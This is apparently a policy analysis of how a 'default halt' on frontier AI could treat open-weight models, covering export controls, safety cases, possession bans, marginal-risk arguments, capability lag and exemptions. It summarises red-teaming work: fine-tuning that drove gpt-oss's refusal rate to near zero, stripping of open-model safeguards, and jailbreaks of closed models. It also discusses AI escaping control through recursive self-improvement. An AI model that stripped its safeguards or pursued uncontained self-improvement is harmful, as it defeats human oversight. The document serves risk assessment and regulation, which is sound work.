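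In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that many users depend on and few companies control. Once Model D is public, its weights are no longer a chokepoint, but the chips needed to run or retrain it at scale still are.

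A new American rule on chips shows how this might work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence when overseas data centres use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supplied such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they face future export restrictions. They can continue in the meantime, so the rule amounts to a small retroactive review of existing services.

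The rule could make it harder for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, to train a successor on rented chips abroad. It would not stop a French or American company from running Kimi K3, because whether a licence is needed depends on where the companies and data centres are based, not on the model. A default halt could use the same licensing system but require applicants to say which model the chips would run. It would still not affect data centres in China that use Chinese chips.

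An order against the developer would achieve less. The Trump administration reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send to named foreign organisations. That might slow the company's future work, but it would not affect anyone's copy of Kimi K3. The June order against Anthropic was effective because the company still had the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even so, its legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said it was novel to claim that access to a model is an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the question unsettled. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the order and advertised that any business could download it. No order to Z.ai could now affect GLM-5.2's users the way the June order affected Anthropic's customers.

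### Who owes the safety case for Model D

A safety case for Model D could come from its original developer, from a company that hosts it or from nobody.

The developer has the training records and decided to publish the model, but it cannot withdraw the copies if the regulator rejects its case. Punishing the developer would not undo the publication, and would be hard to justify if publication was legal at the time. The developer may also be abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Xi Jinping has endorsed both open-source AI and "controllability", and that Beijing has not decided how to balance them, so a British or American regulator could not count on Beijing's help.

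Asking the developer for information would be more realistic. A regulator could require training records and test results from any company that wants to sell its other models in the country. MacCarthy similarly suggests using market access as leverage to get foreign and domestic developers to follow safety rules.

The host should then have to obtain permission. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* recommends aiming each rule at whoever controls the relevant decision, and a host decides whether Model D runs on its servers, who can use it there and how that use is monitored. The host can therefore make promises in a safety case that the original developer cannot. The same weights might be approved for a supervised service but not for download.

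A host would probably reply that refusing permission achieves nothing, since a criminal can run a private copy. This is a fair point about harms that need only one good answer from the model, but it is much weaker for harms that require thousands of copies working at once, or for people who could use a website but not set up a server. The regulator should therefore assess how much risk the service adds, and not discount that risk merely because other copies exist.

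If several hosts want to offer Model D, they could avoid duplicate testing by sharing one assessment of its abilities. Each could then add evidence about its own monitoring and security. If nobody submitted a case for a model, no one could legally host it at scale. This could happen to an older model that few customers want, or to one whose developer refuses to provide its records.

### Who owes the safety case for Model E

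Whoever made Model E can best explain the changes, and should have to provide the safety case if they are a company that trains the model on a large scale or sells access to it. Many others who modify models are anonymous accounts or individuals with no money for testing. The EU's one-third guideline would make almost none of them responsible as providers. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications take very little computation, so they fall below any threshold based on it.

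The case for Model D cannot simply carry over to its derivatives either. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original model is weak evidence about its derivatives, because someone may have removed the safeguards or added tools. People can modify a model and upload it for others to modify again, and each step makes it harder to establish who is accountable. A compressed version of Model D might need only a few tests to confirm that it behaves the same way, but a version that had been trained further would need a fuller assessment.

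If the modifier cannot write a safety case, the responsibility should pass to the company that hosts Model E. Hosts would then refuse most derived models and offer a few well-documented ones. This would hurt small developers whose harmless models no host wanted to pay to assess. A regulator could reduce this harm by exempting models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. European product liability law already gives companies that deploy a modified model some reason for caution, since they may have to pay for the harm it causes, but only after someone has been hurt.

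Nobody would have to provide a safety case for a version of Model E that one person makes and runs at home. A law could require that person to provide one, but few people would comply and hardly anyone would check.

### Banning possession

A ban on possession would apply to everyone in the country, including people who keep a private copy of the weights on a disk and never run it. The legal difficulties are greatest in the United States, where weights might count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they do, but thinks any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections anyway.

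American courts have decided similar questions about software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government could make the same argument about Model D, and add that people can read source code but can't read trillions of weights. Researchers would answer that they study weights and share them to communicate their results.

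Private possession has extra protection if the material is speech. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed a ban on possessing child pornography because of the harm to children. A grave enough harm can therefore justify a possession ban, but the government has to show the harm. A default halt applies while the danger is still unknown, so the government might have no evidence that Model D would cause such harm.

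The burden of proof would also be a problem if a halt required a licence to share Model D or publish Model E. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected and to get a prompt decision from a court. A default halt makes the applicant prove safety and may make the applicant wait months for a decision. If courts treated weights like films, they would probably strike down this part of the rule. Limits on running Model D for thousands of customers would be easier to defend because they regulate a service.

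Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce, because police could find weights stored on a disconnected disk only by searching private computers. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that a ban would only stop legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child pornography despite similar objections. He is right that a law can be useful even if some people break it, but weights are harder to confiscate than guns because the owner of a seized disk may have other copies. MacCarthy also claims that bad actors would need Hugging Face or a large cloud company, but people who downloaded the weights before the ban and have their own hardware would need neither.

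The strongest argument against a possession ban is that it would harm safety research. University groups need the weights to find out what Model D can do and how to defend against it. They would be among the first to delete their copies, while criminals would keep theirs. A research exemption would help, but officials would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and an amateur who found a serious flaw might be afraid to report it.

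### Whether limiting large-scale use is enough

A legislature could instead let people keep Model D but require permission to run or train it on a large scale. Regulators would supervise hosts, large compute rentals and big private data centres, and leave small users alone. This would be fairly practical to enforce, since a building full of AI chips is much harder to hide than a disk. It would also avoid most of the free-speech problem.

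A limit on computing scale would substantially reduce the risks from speeding up AI research or running a large group of hacking agents, because both take a great deal of computation. It would do less to prevent someone from using a model to make a biological weapon. That might take a few hundred answers, which a single server could produce in an afternoon, so the limit would do little more than keep supervised services from helping. Governments would have to rely on other defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

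The limit would also need regular revision, because running a model gets cheaper. Gomes cites estimates that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the cost of running an unchanged Model D would halve roughly every two years, and compressed versions could cut it much faster. Chips also become more powerful, so a rule that let anyone use eight chips would allow more computation each year. Legislators could avoid this by setting the limit in operations per second, and the regulator could lower it as people found ways to get better results from the same amount of computation.

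## New open-weight releases under the rule

A regulator can do little about Model D except limit how people use it, because its developer published the weights before the start date. The regulator can still refuse to let the developer publish a successor after that date. Under a default halt, the developer would need an accepted safety case for publication, which is much harder to write than a case for running the same model on its own servers.

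### What a case for publication has to prove

The safety case for a hosted model covers a particular service and holds only within limits, such as the 10% allowance for further training in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. A developer that publishes weights cannot enforce such limits. Other people will train the model as much as they like, and nobody can withdraw it while the developer revises the safety case. The safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for every version others could make and every setting in which they might use it.

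The safety case for an open-weight release has to hold for as long as people keep copies, and attacks get cheaper over time. If hardware costs keep falling by about 30% a year, fine-tuning that costs $1 million today will cost about $170,000 in five years, even without better methods. No developer can prove much about what attackers will be able to do in 2040, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a case that covers a fixed period, perhaps five years, and assumes that attackers' budgets will grow and their methods will improve over that time.

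Mistakes also matter more with published models, because a publisher that underestimates one cannot tighten a filter the next day, as the company behind a hosted model can. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), written at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, therefore recommends a wider margin of safety. It concludes that a published model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

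### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI did part of this work before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. It imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It did what this attacker would do, using its best internal methods.

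The first round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Further training aimed to make it as good as possible at hacking contests and at biology with the help of a web browser.

In biology, the resulting model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and scored lower on the others. It answered written questions very well but did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It also scored below o3 in hacking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

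OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but was able to offer it to customers because it hosted the product and could put safeguards around it. For gpt-oss, the company wanted to know whether the model would stay below that level without its safeguards.

This is good evidence about attackers in 2025, since few of them had training methods as good as OpenAI's. It would be only part of a safety case under a default halt. The team did not test whether an attacker could make the model better at improving AI systems, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that respect. "Below High" is also not a probability, so a regulator could not compare it with a ceiling such as the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself, although the non-profit SecureBio helped with some of the biology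 tests.

### The rest of the case

Tse and colleagues would require tests like OpenAI's for every frontier open-weight release. They would also have developers try other ways of tampering with a model, such as editing its weights directly, compressing it or merging it with another model. They say that audits of these models need full access to the weights.

One classification divides possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. The strongest can help the weakest. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the modified model, after which an ordinary user only has to download it. A safety case therefore cannot rely on novices lacking the skill to modify the model themselves.

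The decision on a new open-weight release depends on what the modified model could do, who might misuse it, where people would run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The last factor complicates a safety case because defences vary between countries. A country that checks orders for synthetic DNA can tolerate a more capable model than one that doesn't, but published weights reach both on the same day, so the developer would have to assume the weaker defences.

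A model falls into a green, yellow or red zone. The developer may publish a green model in full, may release a yellow one only in stages or to approved users, and must suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer has to rely on others, such as download sites and hosts, to act.

The framework lacks two things that a default halt would need. It relies on "holistic judgment" to set the thresholds for a release, which would make it hard for a developer to know in advance what it had to prove. It also leaves out loss of control, because there is no substantial evidence that publication makes this risk worse than hosting does. Under a default halt, missing evidence counts against the developer. Publication also gives reason to worry about this risk, since nobody can switch off every copy of a published model that misbehaves.

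A complete case for release would describe the most dangerous version of the model that a well-funded attacker could produce and estimate how much producing it would cost. It would cover loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. Outside testers would have to repeat the attacks. The developer should also describe what it will do before publishing the model, such as giving software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find.

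### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI asked a second question before it published gpt-oss, which was whether the release would give open models new abilities in biology. On most tests, it found, some other open model already scored about as well. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already there. Developers would use it often under a default halt that exempted existing models, because there would always be an exempt model to point to. It runs as follows:

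1. Anyone who would misuse the new model can already download one that is nearly as capable.
2. Publishing the new model therefore adds only the harm that comes from the difference between them.
3. The difference is small.
4. A regulator should refuse a release only if it adds a lot of harm.
5. The regulator should therefore allow this release.

The first premise is often true, but testing it fairly takes work. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. A regulator would want the same fine-tuning attack applied to the new model and its rivals.

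The third premise can fail because a small gain on a test may be enough to complete an attack. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Despite this moderate average gain, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The four models that had done this in earlier tests were all closed. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

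The fourth premise conflicts with the default halt. A developer under such a rule has to show that the risk is acceptably low, but a comparison with Model D shows only that the risk is about the same as before. That proves very little if nobody has shown that Model D is safe.

### Small steps that add up

The argument that a new model is only slightly better than one already public becomes more dangerous each time it is repeated. The scores of five open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of general ability show how this could happen. A Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026, and GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 reached 149.9 and 151.6 in April. Each developer could truthfully have told a regulator that its model was less than two points better than one already public, but the total increase was almost six points in nine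 months.

Suppose a regulator allows any release that beats the best public model by at most *d* points. After *n* releases,

total increase = *n* × *d*.

If each release could gain up to two points, four releases could add eight, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A general index is only a rough guide to danger, but gains would add up the same way on a test of hacking or biology. Measurement error makes the problem worse. The confidence interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a regulator would have struggled to prove that the model was any better than its predecessor.

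If Model D were exempt, developers would cite it to justify releasing its successor, and then cite the successor to justify the next release. This process would start from a level of risk that no regulator had approved.

Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can build up, and ask developers to review the total periodically. But they also want the amount of testing to depend on how a model compares with the best closed models, so a model of a given ability would need less testing as closed models improved. Closed models are also a poor baseline because their developers can watch for misuse, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

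A fixed baseline would solve most of this, as it does for upgrades to hosted models. The regulator would compare every new release with the open models that existed on the start date, or with a later release whose total risk it had accepted. All developers would have to share any allowance above that baseline, which would be unfair to whoever applies last. It would be simpler to have no allowance and require a full safety case for anything more dangerous than the baseline.

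Supporters of open models reasonably reply that if a new model is no more dangerous than Model D after the strongest possible attacks on both, refusing it doesn't hinder attackers, but does deprive ordinary users of a model that might be cheaper, better in their language or harder to misuse by accident. A default halt should have a short procedure for such releases. The developer would name a public model, put both models through the same attacks and show that its own is no more dangerous afterward.

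This reply doesn't help a developer whose model is slightly more dangerous than any public model. For hacking, it also gets weaker over time, because software companies fix the flaws that Model D can find, and a new model with the same score might find different ones.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

How much the marginal-risk argument would permit depends on which models people can already download, and the best of those are only a few months behind the best closed models.

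AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from 17 July 2026, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

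CAISI tested the same model and got a similar result for hacking, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's most recent general estimate, from 29 May, is an average lag of four months since January 2026. The estimate is based on scores on the group's combined index, which covers many skills. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had widened slightly from the group's October 2025 estimate of about three months.

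GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's separate hacking index in October, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. The newest estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days until an open model reaches a score a closed model had already achieved.

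| Source | Date | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Combined index of many benchmarks, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | 17 July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | 16 October 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
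| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Earlier closed models' scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills and because the lag shrinks with each strong open release, then grows until the next one. All of them compare released models, so they understate how far open models lag behind the strongest models that companies keep in-house.

AISI's later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the institute's estimate had broadly held. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June. Within five months, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

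A regulator can make some use of a lag of several months. By the time a developer applies to publish a model's weights, companies will usually have hosted similarly capable models for a while, and their records of misuse would be better evidence than most laboratory tests. Software companies can also use the time to strengthen their defences, though they may need longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

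### Whether to allow frontier releases at all

The strictest position is that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models. A default halt could have this result without a separate ban. Safeguards on published models don't last, so a model that would be dangerous without them would fail its safety case. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because safeguards matter as much as the model. The article also reports that testers at Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models. Hosting a model therefore doesn't guarantee its safety, but a host can fix these weaknesses.

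A more moderate position is to release models in tiers or stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai documented 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thought Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds.

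The delay helped defenders, but it ended with full publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks, whereas Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. The Firefox study came out two months later. A staged release is most useful if the regulator can stop it at any stage, and a default halt could require approval for each one. Some models might stay permanently at the stage where only approved users have access.

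Many companies regard restrictions on open-weight models as self-defeating. The industry letter against broad restrictions followed the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. PPC Land reports that the letter had 77 signers on 24 July, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Google and OpenAI among them. Supporters of open models argue that defenders can adapt the models and run them on their own machines, and that a ban would leave attackers with foreign models and everyone else with fewer choices. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of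 open ones.

These are strong arguments against banning all open models, but weaker ones against refusing a few of the most dangerous, because most businesses and researchers could manage with less capable ones. The defence argument also depends on the threat. Z.ai's list of flaws supports it for hacking, where a defender can often fix a flaw once it is found.

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei worries that biology could be different, because a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He still opposes banning open weights as a category and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He would keep advanced chips out of China, act against companies that copy American models through large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models,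 open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei's plan fits a default halt fairly well, since it judges models by what they can do. But he does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails, and giving hosted and open models the same test would not settle that. A hosted model with a dangerous ability might pass because of its safeguards, while the same model would fail as an open release unless the developer could remove the ability before publication. Amodei hopes that new training methods will help developers do this. One approach puts selected abilities into separate parts of a model, which the developer can leave out when publishing the rest. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

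### Releases from countries outside the rule

If only one country adopted a default halt, developers elsewhere could keep publishing models that its citizens would download. The United States already faces this problem with Chinese models, and its 2026 debate over them shows that a government has few good options.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the White House could impose sanctions on the Chinese companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to train Kimi K3. By October, Zhou reports, the government had neither put the companies on the Entity List nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to copy, partly by preventing users from editing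 a conversation's history.

In November, officials were considering a much milder measure, described in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Companies would have to announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not address misuse.

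Amodei makes the same objection to a ban on business use, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He concludes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Z.ai's delay and its part in writing the November framework suggest that at least one Chinese developer accepts some of the same principles. But both steps were voluntary, and a competitor could ignore them.

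Without an agreement, a country with a default halt could treat a new foreign model much like Model D and supervise the domestic hosts that offer it. It would also have to decide whether foreign releases raise the baseline for its own developers. Always raising it would let the country with the loosest rules set the standard for everyone, while never raising it would bar domestic developers from publishing models that their customers can already get from abroad.

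Whether a foreign release raises the baseline could depend on the type of harm, as the treatment of Model D's hosts does. It should raise the baseline for harms that need only a few answers from a private copy, because refusing an equally capable domestic model would not prevent them. For harms that need large-scale computing, the regulator should keep the old baseline.

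## Whether the gaps defeat the purpose of the halt

Foreign releases, private copies of Model D and the work that companies do with Model B would all let some progress continue during a halt. An opponent of the halt could use these gaps to argue that it is pointless, and a supporter could use them to argue for a stricter one. The reasoning would be the same in both cases:

1. A halt with exemptions leaves some activities legal that make AI more capable.
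2. Developers will move money, chips and staff into those activities.
3. The progress they make there will reach the danger that the halt was meant to prevent.
4. The halt therefore fails.

### How strong the hollowing-out argument is

Exempt activities can raise capability. Post-training alone made one of DeepSeek's models far better at mathematics, and METR credits AI tools with speeding up research at Anthropic. The best objection is that much exempt work would produce knowledge but no new capability. A team limited to small experiments can discover a better training method, but it yields no stronger model until someone uses it in a large run, which the halt forbids. In addition, some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

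Discoveries made during the halt would still be available when it ended. A developer could apply three years of them in a single training run and produce a bigger jump in capability than any regulator had seen. The regulator would have to judge that run's safety case with very little experience of similar models.

Developers would probably shift some of their effort to exempt models, just as owners of exempt coal boilers ran them for more hours. But much of the money might leave the industry instead. Investors pay for frontier research because they expect the next model to earn more than the last. If nobody knows when a company may sell its next model, the company might do better to cut its research budget and live on the income from Model A. Even then, it would have chips and researchers it had no other use for, at least at first. It would also be more likely to keep its research teams busy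 if it expected the halt to be short.

The main disagreement is over whether progress exempt from the halt would still lead to the danger the halt is meant to prevent. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is making AI research much easier and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden, runaway rise in capability. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year, and Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

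Both findings describe a company that is free to train new models. The acceleration compounds because each model helps build a better one. A halt on training breaks this cycle unless the exemptions let companies keep upgrading old models. The premise is therefore quite plausible if the halt exempts both Model B and Model C, but much less plausible if it exempts only one of them.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that the halt fails. Postponing a disaster by two years does not prevent it, but those two years could be very valuable. To show that the halt fails, the argument needs an estimate of the delay and some account of how people would use it.

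### How much progress would leak through

Suppose exempt activities supply a share *s* of normal progress, and the halt lasts *T* years. Then

progress during the halt = *s* × *T* years' worth,

delay = (1 − *s*) × *T* years.

If *s* is one-third and the halt lasts three years, AI advances as much as it normally would in one year, so the halt delays later advances by two years.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026. In the example, the best score would rise by 14 points in three years instead of 42. Starting from Claude Fable 5's score of 162, it would reach 176 instead of 204. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the index measures performance on tests, which is only loosely related to danger.

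One-third is a guess, but not an arbitrary one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI estimated that better software cuts the computation needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. Suppose that companies also use five times as much training compute each year, and that a doubling is worth the same from either source. Then

share of progress from better methods = ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 5) ≈ 0.53.

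A halt that froze the size of training runs but did not restrict research on methods might allow about half of normal progress, or one-third after accounting for the large experiments it would also stop.

The share would probably change, because companies would get better at whatever remained legal. The table compares three paths over a three-year halt.

| Share of normal progress in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total progress | Index points | Delay |
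|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 year's worth | 14 | 2 years |
| 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 1.5 years' worth | 21 | 1.5 years |
| 1/3, 2/3, 4/3 | 2.3 years' worth | 33 | 8 months |
| No halt | 3 years' worth | 42 | None |

On the path where the share doubles every year, progress from exempt work exceeds the whole industry's old pace in the third year. That could happen only if AI were speeding up research enormously, in which case progress without a halt would also be much faster than 14 points a year. The table therefore understates the delay on that path.

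Recent history is a better reason to worry about a rising share. Epoch AI found that the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The faster trend since September 2024 comes from reasoning models, which developers make largely through reinforcement learning. If a legislature had frozen pre-training in the summer of 2024 but exempted reinforcement learning as a minor finishing step, it would have allowed the technique behind most of the progress that followed.

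Drafters can't predict the next such technique, so the law should let the regulator withdraw an exemption quickly. The regulator could also measure the leak as it happens by retesting existing models every few months with the best tools and prompts available. If the top score rose by 5 points in a year, *s* would be about 5 ÷ 14, or 0.36. The measurement would be rough, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. It would also miss methods that companies had discovered but not yet used.

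### Three purposes of a halt

People support a halt for different reasons, and a gap that ruins it for one purpose may hardly matter for another.

One purpose of the halt is to cap how capable any AI system can become, because systems beyond some level might escape human control. The only gaps that matter for this purpose are those that let somebody exceed the cap, so thousands of small fine-tuned versions of Model D would not matter. The most serious gaps are upgrades to hosted models and the use of in-house models for AI research, since companies already at the frontier control both.

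Another purpose of the halt is to limit misuse of abilities that AI already has. That risk depends mainly on how many people can use a dangerous ability without supervision, so the important gaps are published weights, weak safeguards and careless hosts. A halt on training does little about any of them.

The arithmetic separates these two purposes clearly. Suppose a halt holds the leading companies at 162 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July, and Mozilla reported the same five-point gap between open and closed models on 1 September. Open models normally stay a few months behind because closed models keep improving. If closed models stopped, an open-weight developer outside the rule that kept up the normal pace would close the gap in

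5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years,

or a little over four months.

The most capable system in the world would still score 162, so the cap would have held. But the halt would have failed to limit misuse, because anyone could now download a model with that score and strip out its safeguards, whereas before they would have had to get past a company's filters and account checks.

A foreign developer could also break the cap by continuing past 162. That is harder than catching up, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and copy its published methods, which a developer in front can't do. The cap would still eventually depend on an agreement with other countries or control over their chip supply.

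Time alone does not make a dangerous release safe either. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects that by 2035 Claude Fable 5.2 will be trivial to jailbreak and help with biological weapons will be as deadly as it is today. Mcmurchie worries less about that model, which Anthropic can switch off, than about an open equivalent that could appear next year. Delay helps more against hacking, since companies can use the time to fix their software.

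A halt can also buy time for safety research. If danger begins *D* points above today's frontier and the halt stays in force, then

years until danger = *D* ÷ (14 × *s*).

If *D* is 28 points, researchers have two years without a halt and six years with a halt that allows a third of normal progress. Nobody knows the true value of *D*, but this example shows that a halt with gaps can still triple the time available. The extra years help only if people use them for safety research, which a halt does not fund.

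This purpose also gives a way to judge the exemption that safety researchers want for Model B. Suppose access to the model makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, but makes exempt capability progress twice as fast because companies misuse the permission. The danger then arrives in half the time, and researchers finish only three-quarters as much work before it does. The exemption is worth having only if it speeds up safety research by a larger factor than capability progress. The case for giving researchers access therefore depends partly on strict limits on what they may do with the model.

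### The argument that open-weight models can wait

If the main purpose of the halt is to cap capability, a legislature might do best to leave open-weight models alone for now. danielms (2026) makes this argument in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* and discloses working for a company that serves such models.

According to danielms, the biggest present danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more powerful AI until nobody can contain it. Preventing this requires stopping frontier development, but not banning open models or data centres. Current open models cannot start this process themselves because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough. Smaller companies could not use them to start it either, because AI research and training take huge amounts of computing power. The models inside frontier companies are far ahead of open ones,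 and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening.

The claim about computing power is the strongest part of this argument. The evidence for a widening gap is weaker. danielms cites METR's November assessment, but that measured how fast Anthropic was improving, not its distance from open models. Among released models, Raschka puts the best open one only 93 days behind. Companies' unreleased models are further ahead, though outsiders can't say by how much.

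Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also plays down the threat of a takeover by open models. It estimates that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If developers learned to control closed models but open ones were dangerous, they would have about six months to warn everyone and use the stronger closed models to help prepare.

But a successful halt would remove this lead. Closed models stay ahead because their developers keep training better ones, which is what danielms wants to stop. Within months of a halt, open models could reach the level of the closed models that already help with research at frontier companies. Nobody would then have a stronger system to help with the defence.

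The frontier companies could use open models too. If the halt forbade a company to use Model B for AI research but exempted Model D, the company could download Model D and continue its research on its own idle chips. danielms is right that small companies lack the computing power for this, but the companies most affected by a halt have the most.

This reply shows that the halt has to cover large-scale AI research whichever model a company uses for it. It does not show that governments should ban open-weight models or postpone a frontier halt until they have a plan for them. danielms's argument also does not address misuse. Someone who mainly fears a biological attack has good reason to consider open models urgent, since an attacker might need only one server.

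### A narrower ban on AI that builds better AI

The largest gap in capping capability is the use of existing models for AI research. Representative Casar wants to address it directly. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the new Congress and suggested that it might win Republican support, Reason reports. Representative Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would also ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and would add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

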